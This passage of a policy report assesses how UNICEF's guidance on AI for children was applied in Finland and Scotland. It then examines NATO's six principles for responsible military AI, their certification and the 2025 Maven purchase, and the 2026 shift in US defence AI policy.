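These lessons are useful for other designers, but UNICEF's guidance contributed little to them. UNICEF's *SomeBuddy case study* records that the service launched in 2019 and had already helped 1,400 people in its own trial before the draft guidance existed. The company reported savings of €47 million over three years for Finnish schools, health services and courts. If that figure refers to the 2,000 users it had helped by then, the saving is more than €23,000 per user, which seems high when the most common offence was defamation.

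Pauwels (2021), in *How to design AI for children*, found that several pilots shared some difficulties. Engineers needed years to learn to work with doctors and psychologists, and explaining AI to children was hard. The Alan Turing Institute in London found that many public bodies wanted to involve children but did not know how. These findings can help UNICEF improve its tools, but they cannot show that the tools make children safer.

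### Scotland adopts the guidance

Scotland went further than a pilot. In March 2021 the Scottish Government's *Artificial intelligence strategy* promised to "adopt" UNICEF's draft guidance, but then promised only that the government would "consider" the nine requirements in its work. In Tech Policy Press' *Growing up in an AI world* (2021), UNICEF's project team described this as formal adoption.

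From 2022 to 2025 the charity Children's Parliament worked with 140 children, the Turing Institute and the Scottish AI Alliance, which leads work on the strategy. Most of the children were aged 8 to 12 and came from four school classes in Glasgow, Edinburgh, Stirling and Shetland. Children's Parliament's *Exploring Children's Rights and A.I* (2026) lists the children's twelve calls to action, including that companies should not train AI on children's data without asking them and that AI should support teachers without replacing them. The charity turned these calls into a teaching pack for primary schools and five online training modules for people who work with AI.

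The head of the Scottish AI Alliance links the project to the adoption of UNICEF's guidance, so adoption seems to have had a practical result in this case. But Scotland was also writing the Convention on the Rights of the Child into its law, which gave public bodies a separate reason to act. And training materials affect children only if the people who take the training then build or buy AI differently.

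The Scottish Government's *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2031* has since replaced the 2021 strategy, which had adopted UNICEF's guidance. Its foreword emphasises economic growth, productivity and fair work. Its footnotes cite the OECD principles, the EU's AI Act and the 2021 strategy, but not UNICEF's guidance.

### Chatbots and the third edition

UNICEF issued version 2.0 of Nolan's *Policy guidance on AI for children* in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and kept nine requirements. The third edition, *Guidance on AI and children*, followed in December 2025 and has ten. Two are new. The first on the list calls for regulation, oversight and compliance, and the other asks for responsible AI practice that respects human and child rights. Together they appear to replace the old requirement to give governments and businesses knowledge of children's rights. UNICEF seems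 to have concluded that companies needed to be checked as well as informed. Safety moved from fifth place to second, while development and well-being dropped from first to seventh, although the order may not be a ranking.

Generative AI also changed the risks. In 2020 UNICEF discussed AI mainly as a way to detect images of child sexual abuse. By 2025 people were using AI to make such images, so a child could become a victim without ever using an AI system. The new edition covers these images, abusive material in training datasets, and child labour in the AI supply chain.

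It also covers AI companions, chatbots that present themselves as friends. The 2020 draft mentioned chatbots, but by 2025 far more children were talking to them. UNICEF's *AI for children* reports that more than a third of 9- to 11-year-olds in Argentina turn to ChatGPT for information. A privacy notice or an explanation of how the model works does little to help a child who has become attached to a chatbot.

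UNICEF's *Beyond algorithms* acknowledges that little is known about how chatbots affect children's social, emotional and cognitive development, especially in the long term. UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* nevertheless urges regulators to prevent harm instead of reacting to it, and notes that few jurisdictions have rules specific to chatbots. If regulators wait for long-term studies, today's children will grow up before the results arrive, but if they act now, they have little evidence for deciding which features to restrict, or at what age.

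## What do NATO's principles require of military AI?

NATO's defence ministers agreed on six AI principles on 21 October 2021 as part of the alliance's first AI strategy (NATO, 2021). Member states buy military AI themselves, so they could write these principles into their contracts, whereas UNICEF and WHO have to persuade ministries and companies to follow their guidance. NATO published only a summary of the strategy, so outsiders can read the principles but not any further instructions in the full text.

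### Why a military alliance wrote AI principles

One reason was competition. The day before the ministers met, Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's Secretary General, warned that "authoritarian regimes" were racing to develop AI (Kaushik, 2021, *NATO Artificial Intelligence Strategy*). His deputy, Mircea Geoană, had argued in July that closer cooperation would help members keep their technological edge (NATO, 2021).

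NATO's members also fight together, so their systems have to connect. If a Dutch headquarters receives a list of targets from American software, its officers need to know how the Americans tested that software. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies*, Matthew Johnson, then the Pentagon's director of responsible AI, said that if two allies align their testing processes, one may be able to accept the other's certificate without repeating the tests.

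The principles added few new requirements, which probably made it easier for members to agree on them. NATO based the principles on members' existing legal and ethical commitments, and stated that they would not override those commitments. It also expected adversaries to stir up public distrust of military AI, and wanted members to counter this while following the principles.

### Six principles, five with American counterparts

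NATO's Principles of Responsible Use (PRUs) closely follow the five AI principles that the US Defense Department adopted in February 2020, and in places match them almost word for word.

| NATO principle (2021) | What NATO and its members commit to | Words that leave room | US counterpart (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Follow national and international law, including the law of war and human rights law | "as applicable" | None |
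| Responsibility and accountability | Use judgement and care, with clear human responsibility | "appropriate levels" | Responsible |
| Explainability and traceability | Make AI understandable and open to review | "appropriately" | Traceable |
| Reliability | Define each use, and test safety, security and robustness within it | "NATO and/or national" certification | Reliable |
| Governability | Keep AI to its intended functions, and be able to switch it off if it misbehaves | "appropriate human-machine interaction" | Governable |
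| Bias mitigation | Take proactive steps against unintended bias in AI and its data | "minimise" | Equitable |

The Pentagon had no separate principle on lawfulness, though its staff had to follow the law anyway. Governments disagree about how far human rights law applies when their forces fight abroad, and the words "as applicable" in NATO's lawfulness principle let each member keep its own view.

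The American wording is sometimes more precise than NATO's. The Department of Defense's *A Closer Look* makes the department's personnel responsible for AI and requires "relevant personnel" to understand the technology and how its developers built it. NATO's principles call for "clear human responsibility" without specifying who is responsible, and for "appropriately understandable" AI without specifying who should be able to understand it.

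The word "appropriate" is defensible because the PRUs apply to every kind of military AI, and software that schedules truck repairs needs less scrutiny than software that helps choose targets. But NATO's public summary doesn't sort systems by risk, so users have to work out for themselves what is appropriate.

### Flagging vehicles in drone footage

Suppose a NATO member's army buys software that scans drone footage and draws a box around anything that looks like a military vehicle. An analyst checks the boxes and passes likely targets to an officer. This is close to real practice. Fortune's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) cited systems that scan aerial images for targets as an example of what the American principles covered.

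Under the lawfulness principle, the army's lawyers would check before purchase whether the army may collect and use the images. During operations, the law of war requires commanders to do what is feasible to verify that a target is military, and a box on a screen would not normally be enough verification.

To meet the responsibility principle, the army would name the person who approves the software and the person who confirms each target. It is harder to decide how much "judgment and care" the analyst should give each box. If the software draws 500 boxes an hour, one analyst has about seven seconds for each, and the PRUs don't specify whether that is enough.

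Explainability would require records of the training data, the software version and the analyst's decisions, so that investigators could reconstruct a mistaken strike. Explaining why the software drew a box around a particular truck is more difficult. In the presentation *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, Nguyen (2024), an adviser at NATO headquarters, listed AI's "black box" character among the main challenges and noted that it affects the trust of decision-makers and the public.

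Reliability is the most demanding of the six principles. The army would have to define the use, for example spotting vehicles by daylight over farmland, and measure how often the software misses a vehicle or marks the wrong object. If the unit then moved to snow-covered mountains, the earlier tests would no longer apply. But NATO has published no maximum error rate, and an army could define the use so broadly that moving to new terrain would require no new test.

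Governability would also require the army to notice if the software started drawing boxes around ambulances, and to be able to turn it off. The PRUs don't specify how many such errors should trigger a shutdown or who makes that decision. To check for bias, developers would test whether the software mistakes civilian pickup trucks for military ones more often in some regions than in others. If it also flagged people, they would need to test whether it mistakes civilian men for combatants, a danger of targeting software that McDermid describes in *Encoded Bias*.

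*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) applies the NATO and American principles to three reconnaissance uses and treats the software as support for a human decision. NATO's public text does not limit the software to that role. If an army removed the analyst and sent the software's detections directly to an armed drone, the same six NATO principles would apply, with no added requirement for a person to approve each strike.

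### The review board and its certification standard

NATO set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (DARB) in October 2022 to help put the PRUs into practice. According to NATO's (2022) summary of the founding text, the board aims to build trust, guide the adoption of responsible AI, and give members a forum for exchanging practices. Each country nominates one member, who may come from government, universities, companies or civil society. NATO (2023) described a board of lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethicists.

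The board's main product was to be a certification standard. NATO planned it as a process standard, which sets out steps for a project team to follow. For the vehicle software, such a standard might require the team to measure false alarms without setting a maximum rate. NATO's own bodies would have to comply with it "once issued", and until then their project leaders would periodically assess themselves against the PRUs. Member states may choose whether to use the board's tools.

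*NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use* (Philippine News Agency) reports that Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, has said the board sets limits as well as giving guidance. The board's founding text gives it little power to impose limits on a member state and forbids it to put "unnecessary barriers" in the way of adopting AI quickly.

The board started work on the standard in February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of that year, but there is no public sign that it did. In July 2024 NATO still planned to develop a "baseline recommendation" on testing and certifying AI, and McDermid, writing after the end of 2025, said NATO was still developing the certification framework.

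Johnson said in about November 2024 that the Pentagon and NATO had jointly adapted the Pentagon's interactive checklist into a toolkit for the PRUs. The Pentagon had published its own version online, but the NATO version is not public. McDermid also cites a 2026 paper from NATO's Science and Technology Organization that proposes a way to assess AI systems against the PRUs, so NATO's researchers were still proposing ways to measure compliance five years after ministers agreed to the principles. McDermid notes that reducing bias can also make a model less accurate, a trade-off the proposal does not resolve.

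### What changed in 2024

NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024 and kept all six Principles of Responsible Use. The revision responds to generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. NATO considered it "vital" to use this technology as soon as possible, where applicable. The revised strategy also places more emphasis on adversaries' use of AI, including for disinformation during elections.

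The most practical addition is a plan for alliance-wide testing, using test centres linked to NATO's innovation accelerator, DIANA. These centres should be able to determine whether an AI application is safe and complies with the Principles of Responsible Use (PRUs). NATO also promised assessment templates and "measurable steps" to bring AI into members' forces through its defence planning process.

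The reliability principle is hard to apply to generative AI because one model can do many different jobs, as can the chatbots in WHO's 2024 guidance. A headquarters might use the same model to summarise reports and to compare plans of attack. The principle seems to require separate tests for each use, which is slow, but NATO wants to adopt the technology quickly.

### Do the principles restrain anyone?

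Critics can point out that speeding up adoption is one of the strategy's four stated aims. Nguyen's presentation described the 2024 revision as focused on "accelerating responsible adoption". NATO would reply that soldiers won't use tools they don't trust, so responsible design also speeds adoption. That argument is plausible for reliability, since commanders don't want software that misses tanks. It is less convincing for safeguards that slow an attack without making it more effective.

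Within weeks of the strategy's release, Kaushik also objected that phrases such as "appropriate levels" needed explaining and that the public summary did not mention lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Citing Turkey's drones in Libya, Kaushik asked how NATO would treat a member that misused AI itself. UNESCO's member states agreed that life-and-death decisions should not, as a rule, be ceded to AI, but NATO's summary has no equivalent sentence. Governments at a UN arms conference agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether they will be binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

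The best reply is that other rules already bind NATO's members. Most are parties to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges them to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Commanders can also be prosecuted for failing to act when they knew, or should have known, that their troops were committing war crimes.

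Some NATO members also have their own detailed rules. Each part of the UK Ministry of Defence has nominated a senior officer to answer for responsible AI under a national policy called JSP 936, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025).

This reply is more convincing for a missile that picks its own targets than for the vehicle software, which a government might not classify as a weapon. Command responsibility also may not cover a mistaken strike on a civilian truck after a software error, because it concerns crimes and such a strike may not be one. If national law provides most of the constraints on military AI, the PRUs matter mainly as a common vocabulary for allies who want to rely on each other's tests.

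### NATO buys Maven

NATO has since bought a large AI system for its operational command. It completed the purchase of Maven Smart System NATO from the American company Palantir on 25 March 2025, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) by NCIA, the alliance's communications and information agency. The Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which runs NATO exercises, calls Maven the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system for warfighting.

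A NATO representative told the defence publication Janes that the purchase took six months, making it one of the quickest in NATO's history, and that members agreed to consider no other supplier. The representative also said that nine member countries had already proved the software in real operations. Janes reported that after NATO installed it at two headquarters, Vice Admiral Morley said the alliance was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do".

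The 2021 strategy commits NATO to "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before it deploys AI, and project leaders are supposed to assess themselves against the Principles of Responsible Use. The public texts don't require NATO to publish either kind of assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether the principles changed anything about Maven.

The PRUs are easier to see in NATO's investments. Under the *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy 2026* (2026), they guide the NATO Innovation Fund's approach to responsible use when it chooses start-ups and other funds to back. The fund has some leverage because it can turn a company down, but choosing investments carefully is not the same as testing the products.

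### The United States changes course

American policy has moved away from principles similar to NATO's. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of what the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, issued a new AI strategy. The Department of War (2026) memo treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". It calls for soldiers to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", so suppliers could no longer forbid military uses that the law permits.

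The memo does not mention the 2020 principles. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said in a speech that "gone are the days of equitable AI", and redefined responsible AI as truthful AI that the department uses securely and within the law. "Equitable" was the Pentagon's counterpart to NATO's bias mitigation. Lawfulness is still required, and developers might still test whether software confuses civilian and military trucks, since such confusion wastes ammunition. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the strategy did not expressly rescind earlier policy on human control of weapons, which could leave commanders to interpret it differently.

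A presidential memorandum in June 2026 restored some of the older vocabulary. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls for systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable", with commanders accountable for them, which is close to NATO's principles of reliability, governability and responsibility. The memorandum bars suppliers from disabling or changing, without approval, a system that troops depend on, so the decision to switch it off stays with the government. It also orders an updated directive on autonomy in weapons. A month later, Tan (2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there was still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon is also preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the memo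 came two months after Hegseth proposed the command.

European members had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to follow the shared principles, according to *Europeanising NATO* (2026), published by the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian research institute. The paper concludes that Washington has abandoned many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. A European army that buys American targeting software may now have to test it for bias itself or require the supplier to do so in the contract.
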